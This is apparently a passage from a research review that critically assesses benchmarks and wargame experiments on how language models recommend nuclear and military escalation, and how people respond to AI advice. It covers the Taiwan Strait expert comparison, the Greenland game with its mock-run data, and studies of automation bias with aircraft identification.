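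The researchers had a model rewrite answers to general-knowledge questions to find out what the values in between mean. The average score was 0.08 when the model swapped in synonyms, 0.17 when it rearranged the sentences, and 0.37 when it changed the meaning but kept most of the wording. They therefore treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differ in meaning. All five models scored above 0.25, and GPT-4 was the least consistent.

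That threshold is probably too low. The rewrites all started from the same text, whereas two answers written separately will differ in detail even when they recommend much the same thing. One published pair of GPT-4 answers scores 0.73, which is very high. Both answers recommend going to the United Nations, opening talks with China and strengthening the American task force. One also recommends withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs, and the other recommends spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons. Neither plan is much more hawkish than the other. The study shows that the content of the advice varies, but it doesn't show that its aggressiveness does.

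Lowering the temperature made the answers more alike, but at 0.2 they still scored above the threshold. The researchers then set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all the randomness, and reworded the prompt in 20 ways without changing its meaning. For most models, the answers varied about as much as they had at 0.2 with the wording unchanged. A staff therefore can't fix the problem by lowering the temperature, because two officers will rarely phrase a question identically. The models were more consistent when asked how to respond to a specific incident in which an American ship misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest this may be because such a question has fewer reasonable answers.

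### Changing the country or the wording

In the nuclear benchmark, the acting state affected responses much more than the added sentences did. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of responses when the acting state was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States, the lowest share of the nine countries. GLM had the widest gap between the two, at 55% and 13%, and Claude had one of the narrowest, at 14% and 8%. Every model chose nuclear options most often for North Korea except Claude, which chose them most often for Pakistan.

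The differences could reflect bias or good strategic sense. North Korea would probably lose a conventional war against its main enemies, so its threats have to be nuclear. A model may also be predicting what North Korea would do instead of advising it. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the differences may be strategically appropriate and that their design can't determine whether they are.

An earlier benchmark from the same two organisations seems to point the other way. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and turned them into 66,473 questions by swapping countries. The seven models they tested are now outdated. CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, the project's web page, reports, for example, that on questions offering only escalation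 or restraint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time and a small Llama 3.1 model about 45%, close to the 50% expected from random choice.

In that benchmark, the models recommended escalation more often to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* attributes this to the training data but does not test that explanation. The two results may be compatible, since the earlier questions dealt largely with conventional force, which the United States has plenty of. The models also changed between the two studies. Either way, it is not safe to generalise that models push Washington towards escalation. Elbaum and Panter note that the earlier study kept the temperature at 0, so it could not measure how much the answers vary from run to run.

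The nuclear benchmark compared each plain escalation prompt with a version containing two added sentences, which described the situation as a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. With these sentences, DeepSeek's share of nuclear options rose from 16% to 24%. The shares for GPT-5.2 and GLM each rose by about four percentage points, and the other five models showed no statistically significant change. The two sentences always appeared together, so the results don't show which one caused the increases.

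The way a model has to answer may matter more than either sentence. In the first version of the nuclear paper, posted in August 2026, the researchers told the models to reply with a single letter and nothing else. For the version they released in November, they asked for a rationale as well. These are the shares of nuclear options for the seven model families that appear in both:

| Model family | August, letter only | November, with rationale |
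|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7% | 15% |
| ERNIE | 8% | 8% |
| GLM | 14% | 23% |
| Gemini | 14% | 13% |
| Llama | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen | 24% | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 31% | 20% |

GPT went from the lowest rate to the middle of the group, and GLM overtook DeepSeek as the highest. DeepSeek's rate of actual nuclear use fell from 10.7% to 0.8%. In August, the added sentences about survival and a strategic strike had raised Gemini's share of nuclear options from 4% to 21%, but in November they made no difference. The researchers may have changed other things between the versions, including the exact models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of writing a rationale. It does show that a ranking from one run of a benchmark is unreliable.

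Fixed options can also exclude the answer a model would have given. In one scenario, Australia had to choose between bombing another state's nuclear facilities, sabotaging them and doing nothing. DeepSeek answered "D", which did not exist, and explained that it preferred diplomatic and economic measures. The researchers recorded a failure to answer. (Their printed copy of this example labels the bombing "no intervention" and doing nothing "high intervention". This may be only a slip in the appendix, but if the dataset contains it too, the results for that scenario are backwards.)

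### No human answers to compare with

Neither benchmark can show that a model is too hawkish. The nuclear benchmark has no human baseline, that is, no answers from people to the same questions with the same options. The earlier paper states that its questions have no ground truth, and it calls models escalatory only relative to one another. Experts wrote and reviewed the scenarios, and military officers judged a sample of the nuclear ones valid, but their approval of a question does not show how they would have answered it.

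If experts would choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 30% of these scenarios, GLM, at 23%, would be more cautious than the experts. Even ERNIE would look reckless if the experts' rate were only 2%. The experts' rate is hard to guess because the researchers drew the scenarios partly from studies of nuclear crises, and only one of the five options is full restraint. A baseline would also have to cover each acting state, since experts might well advise North Korea and the United States differently.

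Some conclusions don't require knowing how human experts would answer. GLM and ERNIE give different answers, so they can't both match the experts, and a staff's choice of model affects the advice it gets. A model whose answer depends on the order of the options is also flawed by any standard. Variation from run to run is harder to judge, because a panel of experts would also split on a question with two equally good answers.

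Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which announced the nuclear benchmark in December, warns against treating the results as a ranking. It recommends that evaluators repeat each prompt, shuffle the options, and report results for each domain and scenario as well as overall averages. It also recommends varying the country, framing and context, and checking whether the options leave out answers that models would give. The results support all of this advice, and the difference between the August and November versions is a reason to try several answer formats too. The recommendations do not include collecting human answers, and without those the other practices can only describe a model more accurately.

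Scale AI has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells AI products for national security and has called its own staff "the leading evaluation partner for state-of-the-art LLMs", so it stands to gain if governments decide that models need more testing. The researchers have at least published the nuclear scenarios and the models' responses, so outsiders can check the work. They had withheld most of the earlier benchmark because future models might train on it, which could now happen with the nuclear questions.

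## The same game played by people and by models

To judge whether a model escalates too readily, researchers need to know what people would do with the same choices. Matched comparisons provide this, but few exist. In the largest, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams. (The conference version of *Human vs. Machine* reports 107 experts, apparently because it covers only the first half of the sample.)

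### An accident in the Taiwan Strait

The game takes place in 2026. Chinese militia boats are crowding an American carrier group near Taiwan, and some have fired light weapons at a helicopter without hurting anyone. The players are deputies on the National Security Council, who advise the president. He has given them three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

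In the first move, the team recommends rules of engagement, including rules for a new AI-enabled defence system. It can tick any of seven options, ranging from firing on nearby Chinese vessels to holding fire no matter what. Two treatments vary the new system's accuracy (70–85% or 95–99%) and its crew's training (basic or extensive).

The second move begins after the president has switched the system on, whatever the team advised, and it has fired on the militia and caused heavy casualties. The third treatment varies China's posture. In one version, Xi Jinping has said in a secret speech that the time is ripe to take Taiwan, and China claims control of the surrounding sea and airspace. In the other, China condemns the attack but calls for calm, and its boats withdraw. Teams then choose from 14 more options, including diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and invasion. As in the cyber experiment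 by Schneider and colleagues, nobody adjudicates the first move, so it has no effect on the second.

Lamparth and colleagues ran the same game with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. A single model played the whole team. It received the brief and descriptions of six players, wrote about 1,050 words of conversation between the players for each move, and then filled in the team's form. Ten such teams played each of the eight combinations of treatments, for 80 games per model.

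### What counts as a match

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, in the sense that the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as considerable high-level agreement, but failing to find a difference is weak evidence of agreement when the samples are this small. If half the expert teams chose an action, the margin of error on that figure is

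$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{48}}\approx 0.14$$

The true rate among such experts could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 64%. The model's rate is also uncertain, so the two rates would have to differ by about 18 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. For example, a model that chose sanctions in 65% of its games would count as matching experts who chose them in 50%.

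An equivalence test would provide better evidence. Researchers decide in advance the largest gap they will tolerate, say 10 percentage points, and then check whether the data rule out a larger one. For an action that about half the teams choose, this study could not pass such a test even if the experts and the model had the same observed rate, because the usual 90% interval would still extend 15 points in each direction. The data are more precise for actions that almost everyone or almost no one chose.

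The disagreements are more convincing. If a model behaved exactly like the experts, about one of the 21 comparisons would still show a significant difference by chance. GPT-4 had 11 significant differences and GPT-4o had 12, so both clearly differed from the experts on many actions.

Counting matches also treats every action as equally important. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, yet it was 23 percentage points more likely than either newer model to fire on Chinese vessels. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon and, in the second move, to increase defence production. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to let the AI system select targets while a person decided whether to shoot.

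Lamparth and colleagues also plotted each team's full set of choices on a two-dimensional chart, where the models overlapped with the experts and stood apart from random answers. Doing better than random is a weak test for a player that can read the list of options. The chart may also hide some differences, because separating five groups in this way can take up to four dimensions.

The treatments provide a more useful comparison, because an effect can carry over even if a rate does not.

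| Players | Weapon accuracy | Crew training | China's posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | No effect | No effect | Effect |
| GPT-3.5 | No effect | Effect | Effect |
| GPT-4 | No effect | No effect | Effect |
| GPT-4o | No effect | No effect | Effect |

The models' results match the experts' in eight of nine cases, but in five of those eight, neither group showed an effect. With about 24 expert teams on each side of a comparison, the rate of a common action would have to change by nearly 30 percentage points to be statistically significant. The weapon's accuracy may therefore have affected the experts' choices a fair amount without the experiment detecting it. Crew training may also have affected their choices, in which case the one mismatch, from GPT-3.5, would not be an error.

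The other three agreements all concern China's posture, where the treatment was hard to miss. Any player who ignored the technical details and reacted to an openly hostile China would agree with the experts on all three treatments. The comparison also records only whether a treatment had an effect, so a model could respond twice as strongly as the experts, or with different actions, and still count as agreeing with them.

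### One model writing for six people

Whether the models were more aggressive than the experts depended on how much conversation they wrote first. Lamparth and colleagues measured aggressiveness by subtracting the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones and adjusting for the total. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more aggressive when they wrote a conversation than when they went straight to the form, which brought them closer to the experts. GPT-4o ended up more aggressive than the experts.

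Payne leaves out this dependence when he summarises the study as finding that models were significantly more aggressive than experts. All three models responded to China's posture, contrary to his claim that they could not represent differences between opponents. They did ignore differences between the players on their own team.

Some of the increase in aggressiveness may come from the scoring, which Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge is subjective. Twelve of the 14 options in the second move count as aggressive, including "defend" and gathering foreign intelligence. Only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory. Longer conversations led the models to choose more actions, and a team that starts with diplomacy will look more aggressive with almost every option it adds. But the scoring can't explain the whole increase, because longer conversations also made the models less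 likely to hold fire in the first move.

The conversations were poor imitations of a meeting. In the published samples, each player usually speaks only once, states a preference and rarely disagrees with anyone. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted when they told the models that players must discuss the options before agreeing. The newer models wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5. One model wrote all six parts, which probably contributed to the harmony. Six separately prompted models might argue more, but the researchers did not test that.

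The models also failed to reproduce differences between people. Changing the players' age, gender or professional background had no significant effect on any action. Neither did describing everyone on a team as a "strict pacifist" rather than an "aggressive sociopath". This null result is much more informative than the null results for the treatments, because real pacifists and sociopaths would surely differ by more than about 16 percentage points, the difference that would normally have been significant with 80 games in each version.

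Hogan and Brennen's hawk and dove prompts, by contrast, told simulated national leaders what to prioritize, and they greatly changed how often war broke out. In the Taiwan game, the prompts gave a personality to someone playing an official who already had orders from the president, and the models seem to have responded as the official rather than as that person. A researcher can make a model hawkish by giving it hawkish goals, but this does not show that the model can predict what a hawkish person would do in a given job.

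Lamparth and colleagues also tested the models without the president's three priorities in the brief. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 was 17 percentage points more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. It may have given most weight to the first, protecting American lives. GPT-4 became 24 percentage points less likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but no more likely to shoot first. A staff that uses such models could therefore find that the same orders push two of them towards quite different advice. The experts always had the priorities, so the study can't show how people would respond to their removal.

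The researchers also checked whether teams behaved consistently across the two moves. Expert teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second 94% of the time, compared with 65% for teams that had first de-escalated. GPT-4's figures were similar, at 99% and 73%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were aggressive in the second move about 85% of the time even after de-escalating in the first, so a cautious first move was less predictive of their second. All of these percentages were bound to be high because so many second-move options were classed as aggressive.

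### A cautious model in two other games

In an earlier and much smaller comparison, GPT-4 looked more peaceful than people. Jaffer and Jones (2024) report in *Artificial Instinct* on a December 2023 game at George Mason University that adapted a Stanford scenario about Taiwan. One human team and GPT-4 each played the National Security Council's deputies. University staff played China and responded separately to the human team and to GPT-4.

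The human team threatened force, launched offensive cyber operations and escorted merchant ships through a Chinese blockade. GPT-4 favoured high-level talks and mostly reacted to events. China's players backed down against the humans, but when they faced GPT-4 they attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan.

GPT-4's game ended in a war, but a score based only on its own moves would have rated it more peaceful than the human team. Most model-only studies of escalation emphasise how aggressively a player acts, which is a separate outcome from how badly a crisis ends. One game each for GPT-4 and the human team can't show that GPT-4's caution caused the invasion. China's players were Americans who could hear some of the human team's discussions, which may have affected how they treated each opponent.

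The result does not necessarily conflict with the larger study, in which GPT-4 was also less aggressive than the experts unless it wrote a conversation first. GPT-4's one clear advantage at George Mason was that it suggested things the human team had not considered, such as plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid. The players said afterwards that they would often have adopted such ideas if their staff or an AI assistant had proposed them. But GPT-4 ignored some of the questions it was asked.

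The same institute later had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés, in a November 2025 game described in *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026). In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia judged whether the model's behaviour was realistic. No people played Russia, so this was not a matched comparison.

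The specialists recognised much of the model's behaviour. It invented legal justifications, staged media footage and mapped undersea cables with deniable underwater drones. But it never made a nuclear threat or did anything disproportionate, and the specialists thought real Russian leaders would be more volatile. Some participants also felt the model increased the pressure whatever NATO did. One of its moves, a proposal for a UN conference on the Arctic environment, seemed to serve no particular Russian aim.

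The model probably showed restraint in large part because its instructions included a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. In Payne's tournament, where the rules rewarded escalation, nuclear signalling was almost universal. The two studies used different models, so they don't isolate the effect of the rules, but the contrast is consistent with models escalating when their instructions make it worthwhile. Expert ratings are also a weaker test than a matched comparison with human players, because the specialists might have found a human team playing Russia too rational as well.

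### Newer models and graduate students

No published comparison with national security experts appears to use a model newer than GPT-4o. The best evidence on recent models comes from Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, who compared six of them with students in American graduate programmes. The students had taken part in four classroom simulations, about the Middle East, the US–China contest over Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a country or organisation and made one economic, one security and one political decision per round, with three to six options for each. These are the shares of decisions on which a model chose the same option as the students:

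| Model | First round (63 decisions) | Second round (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

A player choosing at random would agree with the students 17% to 33% of the time, depending on the number of options. Four of the models clearly did better than that in the first round, but none of them did in the second.

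Solopova and colleagues suggest that average agreement fell in the second round because models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis develops. One simpler explanation is that the wildfire exercise, which produced the highest agreement of the four, had only one round. It accounts for 18 of the first-round decisions and none of the second-round ones, so its absence alone would have lowered the average.

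Second, the models lacked information that the students had, so the second round was not really a matched comparison. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before making their next choices. The published prompt requires a model to decide for every country in both rounds in a single answer, so it had to choose its second move without the results of the first.

Using a single prompt is also a problem because the model decided for both Taiwan and China. A student group playing Taiwan had to guess what the group playing China would do, but the model faced no rival with plans of its own, which removes much of what makes a crisis difficult.

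The study also needs a comparison between one group of students and another. Only one group seems to have made each decision, and a second group might well have chosen differently. Gemini's 54% would be about as good as anyone could expect if two groups would agree just 55% of the time, but poor if they would agree 90% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams playing the same scenario, so they could at least compare the models with a range of human choices.

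Both people and models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. For the models, the increases were too large to be chance. But the wildfire exercise probably had milder options than the geopolitical ones, and the instructors seem to have written a separate list of options for each round. If the second-round options were harsher, severity would have risen even if the players were no more willing to escalate.

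Solopova and colleagues conclude that the models justified their decisions in cooperative terms, with little adversarial reasoning. Their categories make this hard to judge. The most common one, "strategic stability and de-escalation", was the main reason in about a third of the explanations. It covers deterrence and signals to adversaries as well as restraint, so an explanation could be counted there whether it supported a threat or opposed one. Solopova and colleagues also report no such coding of the students' reasons, so the models' reasoning may have been no more cooperative than the students'.

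### Greenland and the record of real crises

If no people have played a game, researchers could compare the models with real governments. Adl and Williams (2026) set out to do this for a dispute over Greenland in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. Each game had five rounds, and each player chose one of eight actions per round. Four of the actions counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric and threatening to leave an alliance.

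The models escalated in 10.7% of their decisions when the prompt was neutral and in 28.6% when it presented an American takeover of Greenland as a real possibility. All eight became more escalatory. When the prompt instead stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, the rate was 10.9%.

Adl and Williams say they have "no direct human baseline". Their paper describes a comparison with the International Crisis Behavior dataset, a catalogue of real crises, but gives no figures from it. Even a completed comparison would be hard to interpret. The dataset leaves out disputes that governments settled before they became crises, so it would make real leaders look more escalatory than they are. It is also unclear what part of a real dispute corresponds to one round of a game. If Denmark sends one ship to the Arctic in a year, that could count as one escalation in five decisions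 or one in several hundred.

The Greenland data have a more basic flaw. Adl and Williams classify 1,160 of their 3,615 game files as mock runs, which a stand-in program produced without calling a language model. They could not confirm that any of the Danish or Chinese games were real, so they base their main conclusions on the English ones. But 317 of the 2,572 English games were also mock runs and another 70 were uncertain, and the number of decisions analysed implies that they included these games in the analysis.

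The effect of the takeover prompt would probably remain without the mock runs, because it is large and they make up only about an eighth of the English games. Another of the paper's main findings is much less secure. Adl and Williams report that the United States gained concessions without coercion in 58 games, which they treat as evidence that only some models can find a peaceful route, but 49 of those games were in Danish or Chinese.

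They recommend having policy students or experts play the same game with the same eight actions. The 28.6% shows how strongly the prompt can affect a model, but until someone runs the game with people, nobody will know whether it would affect them as much.

### Can models stand in for players?

Panda and Reddie would not expect better matched comparisons to settle the matter, because they see a wargame as a way to study human judgement under pressure. Players bring professional beliefs they may never have put into words, and attitudes to risk shaped by their careers. Treating a game between models as a substitute turns that study into a search for the best move. Panda and Reddie therefore consider the results data about models, and think reading them as evidence about human leaders is a category error.

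They are right about what the data are, but data about one group can still help predict what another will do. Green's students were not executives or ministers, yet their role-plays predicted such people's decisions more accurately than game theorists did. The students' record of correct predictions justified using them. Whether models can stand in for people also depends on their record, and they have almost no record of predicting decisions in international crises.

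The objection is strongest when it matters how players reach a decision. Panda and Reddie value games partly for showing how a team can strengthen or restrain its members' aggression. The simulated meetings in the Taiwan game were useless for that because they lacked disagreement. A model might still predict how often experts choose sanctions without reproducing the argument that led to that choice.

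Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, objects to using models as players in matrix games, where players argue for what their moves should achieve and a facilitator decides the outcome. She doubts models will ever play them as professionals do. People arrive with grudges and favourites, forget things and know far less than a model, and Cohen thinks these failings make a game more like a real conflict. She also points out that good designers care more about how players reach decisions than about who wins.

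A player's grudge against the facilitator has little bearing on how a cabinet behaves. Forgetting matters more, because leaders do lose track of warnings and old promises. Payne imitated forgetting by making his models' memory of earlier turns fade, but Cohen argues that nobody knows enough about what people forget to imitate it well. Her examples reflect a more general worry that models leave out the variety of human players. The Taiwan game is good evidence for this, since its simulated pacifists and sociopaths behaved the same way. It is weaker evidence for "ever", because developers have long since replaced the models it used.

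Payne is more optimistic. He thinks simulations can be useful if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. The condition is sensible, but his own tournament could not meet it because it had no human players. It is hardest to meet for decisions about nuclear weapons, where people would most like to use models, because there are hardly any human decisions about nuclear use to calibrate on. Researchers could calibrate a model on how experts choose between sanctions and a blockade, but success there would not guarantee success with nuclear weapons.

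Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that people and models agreed about nuclear use. It describes hundreds of model runs of future wars between the United States and China, some also involving Russia. Nuclear first use tended to occur when a side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, before its survival as a state was in danger. Keay says that tabletop exercises with people led him to the same conclusion.

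This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Keay gave the model a collection of documents that included insights from wargames. If those insights included the idea that leaders turn to nuclear weapons when a regional war is going badly, the model may have repeated it. Keay himself also drew the conclusions from both the exercises and the model runs, and he gives no figures for either. The conclusion may still be right, since players in the two American games in Pauly's archive where nuclear weapons were used turned to them when their troops faced serious defeat. But two games are a small sample, and a model's training data may include accounts of them too.

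Researchers have much more experience of using models in place of people in simpler experiments. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews this work. Models given suitable descriptions of the participants can reproduce how different groups answer surveys, and GPT-4's spread of choices was similar to people's in games about trust, fairness and cooperation. But results change with the wording of the prompt, and some studies found the models more cooperative and altruistic than people.

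That last bias would make models look less aggressive than human leaders, but the best-known wargames suggest that models are more aggressive. There may be no single correction that works across different games, such as assuming that real leaders are somewhat calmer than the model.

The review also reports that more capable models tend to be more deterministic, giving less varied answers. A model standing in for a population of experts has to reproduce their disagreements as well as their average. If 30% of expert teams would order a blockade, a model that never orders one may match the most common choice but miss the possibility a planner most needs to know about. This trend may partly explain why the number of matches fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o in the Taiwan game, though three models from one company are too few to establish that. If the trend holds, newer models are not necessarily better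 substitutes for people, even if they give better advice.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* uses models to check whether a theory, such as the idea that a known end point undermines cooperation, produces the expected behaviour in an artificial setting. It does not treat this as a replacement for experiments with people or surveys of experts. That limit seems about right given the present evidence. Researchers can use model-only games to help choose which treatments to test on people, and a mistake at that stage does little harm.

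Panda and Reddie also suggest that models could support human wargames by drafting scenarios and injects, preparing answers to questions that players are likely to ask, helping a team think through the enemy's options, and searching hundreds of pages of debrief notes for moments when players' reasons did not fit their decisions. None of these roles requires the model to behave like a person. Designers would still need to check its work, since a biased inject can steer human players just as a biased umpire can.

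In *Position*, Matlin (2026) argues that nobody should use a wargame involving language models to inform plans or policy without a safety case, which is a documented, auditable argument that the system is safe for that use. For now, he would use open-ended games to stress-test the models themselves, particularly those that may influence real decisions. Used this way, a game succeeds when it exposes a fault before a staff relies on the model. The fault might be that every adviser agrees, or that a president's order to avoid escalation makes a model more willing to shoot. The model does not need to resemble a human leader for such a test to work, but the test does not show how people would respond to the faulty advice.

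## Experiments in which people decide with AI advice

An AI adviser's bad recommendation does no harm until someone acts on it. Suppose that a model recommends a strike in 20% of crises and that the staff follow this advice 30% of the time. The share of crises that end in a strike through this route is

$$0.20\times 0.30=0.06$$

or 6%. A model-only game can help to estimate the first number but not the second, which depends on people.

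The 6% doesn't measure the model's effect on how often the staff strike, because they might have ordered some of those strikes anyway, and the model's advice in the other 80% of crises may stop them from ordering others. If they strike in a share $b$ of those other crises, their overall rate is $0.06+0.80\,b$. Suppose the same staff would strike in 10% of crises without AI. If $b$ is 10%, access to the model raises their rate to 14%. If $b$ is 5%, the rate stays at 10%, and if $b$ is 2%, it falls to 7.6%, even though the model is equally hawkish in all three cases.

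Advice can also change which options a staff considers. Officers who reject a recommended strike may settle on a blockade because it seems moderate by comparison, and the calculation would not include this effect. Measuring the total effect requires an experiment in which some teams receive AI advice and others do not.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice more readily than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine is reliable.

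Both relying too heavily on automated systems and rejecting their correct output have contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which three people died partly because of failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification. An organisational habit of relying on the automated settings made the accidents more likely. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

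Automation bias can lead people to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission). A staff could make an error of omission if a model's summary of the day's cables left out an offer of talks and nobody read the originals.

People who seem to show automation bias may instead be following orders. Rautenbach cites reports that Israeli officers took as little as 20 seconds to check each target listed by Lavender, an AI system, though he notes that the reports are largely unverified. Kahn and colleagues think the reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If a commander tells officers to approve whatever the system lists, training them to be more sceptical will not help much.

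Researchers can't identify either bias without knowing how good the advice is. Accepting nine recommendations out of ten is careless if half of them are wrong but sensible if nearly all are right. The quality of the advice is easy to check when the task is to identify an aircraft, but few crises have an answer that everyone would later agree was correct. In a crisis game, researchers can measure how often advice changes people's decisions, but it is much harder to show that people relied on it too much.

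### Identifying aircraft with an AI's help

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this kind of advice in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer.

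The researchers scripted the recommendations, so no AI took part. They randomly varied whether the adviser was described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in training, and whether its recommendation was correct. About one round in nine had no recommendation.

Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This understates how often they deferred to it, because the advice contradicted their first answer in only about half of those rounds. There were two possible answers and the advice was correct about half the time, so this share did not depend on the respondents' skill. If people rarely changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, they gave in to contradictory advice about 46% of the time.

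Labeling the adviser as an AI made little difference. Respondents switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. One regression seems to show 4.5 percentage points more switching with AI advice overall, but it groups rounds with human advice together with rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch. That grouping would produce a gap of about that size even if people treated AI and human advisers identically.

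The main finding concerns what people already knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined respondents' knowledge of AI, their familiarity with it and their experience of using it into an index of "AI background". They then estimated how often people at each level would switch after AI advice:

| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
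| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Overall background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

They interpret the pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Complete novices distrust AI, people with some background trust it too much, and those with the most background know when to question it.

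The last row comes from a logistic regression that includes the square of the background index, so that the estimated curve can bend. With $p$ as the probability of switching and $B$ as the index, which runs from 0 to 1,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=c+1.289\,B-1.547\,B^2$$

where $c$ stands for the respondent's other characteristics. The curve peaks at $B=1.289/(2\times1.547)\approx0.42$. The 16% in the table appears to be its value at $B=1$, but no respondent scored above about 0.9, where the equation gives roughly 19%. That is almost the same as for complete novices. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the right-hand end of the knowledge curve also rests on very few people.

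The unadjusted rates also rise and then fall, so the pattern is probably real, but it is small. It also shows reliance on the advice rather than bias, since respondents who corrected a mistake by taking good advice count as having switched. A ministry choosing officers to work with an AI adviser has little reason to expect a background in AI to make a large difference.

**West Point cadets.** Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original respondents who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the advice against a guide.

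When the AI was wrong, the cadets changed their answer to match it in an estimated 8.3% of rounds, compared with 18.2% for the public. The paper's headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are about half as large because they also count rounds in which the AI was right. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch to match a well-tested adviser as one still in training, but the difference was small among the public. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group.

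Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets' greater skill at the task may also explain it. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. That is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend an answer. The difference in judgement remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups also differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered three years later for a small course bonus.

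The study's result on algorithm aversion is much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. But they defined following the advice as changing one's answer to match it, so a cadet who was right and kept the same answer when the AI's advice matched it would count as having rejected correct advice. The analysis must include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, because it covers 516 of the roughly 524 easy rounds with AI advice (each cadet saw five easy rounds, and about four-ninths of those had advice). The figures therefore don't show that either group was averse to AI.

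These results give a rough idea of how much the second number in the strike example can vary. Wrong advice can only mislead people whose first answer was right. If first answers were as accurate as those in the practice rounds, wrong advice led cadets to abandon a correct answer about 11% of the time and the public about 35% of the time. With a model that recommends a strike in 20% of crises, those rates would lead to strikes in about 2% and 7% of crises. Neither figure is a forecast, because judging the shape of a tail in ten seconds is unlike a staff's decision on a strike. But a threefold difference between groups of similar age is a good reason to measure how staffs respond to advice instead of assuming it.

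### When experts know that AI is involved

Studies with more experienced participants and more realistic decisions have mostly described an AI system to participants without letting them use one. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with US national security experts. In one, the experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. In the other, a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops, and the experts thought retaliation was more justified if the weapon was AI-enabled than if only human operators were involved.

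The first result is some of the most direct evidence on AI and the use of force. It suggests that distrust of AI can restrain people, but the effect depends on what the AI reports. An expert who doubts an AI's report that the enemy is preparing to attack may hold fire, but the same expert might also doubt a report that the enemy is standing down. The experiment also predates the widespread use of chatbots, and experts who now use one every day may distrust AI less.

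The second result, which is not about advice, suggests a separate route to escalation. A staff that uses no AI may respond more harshly because the other side uses it.

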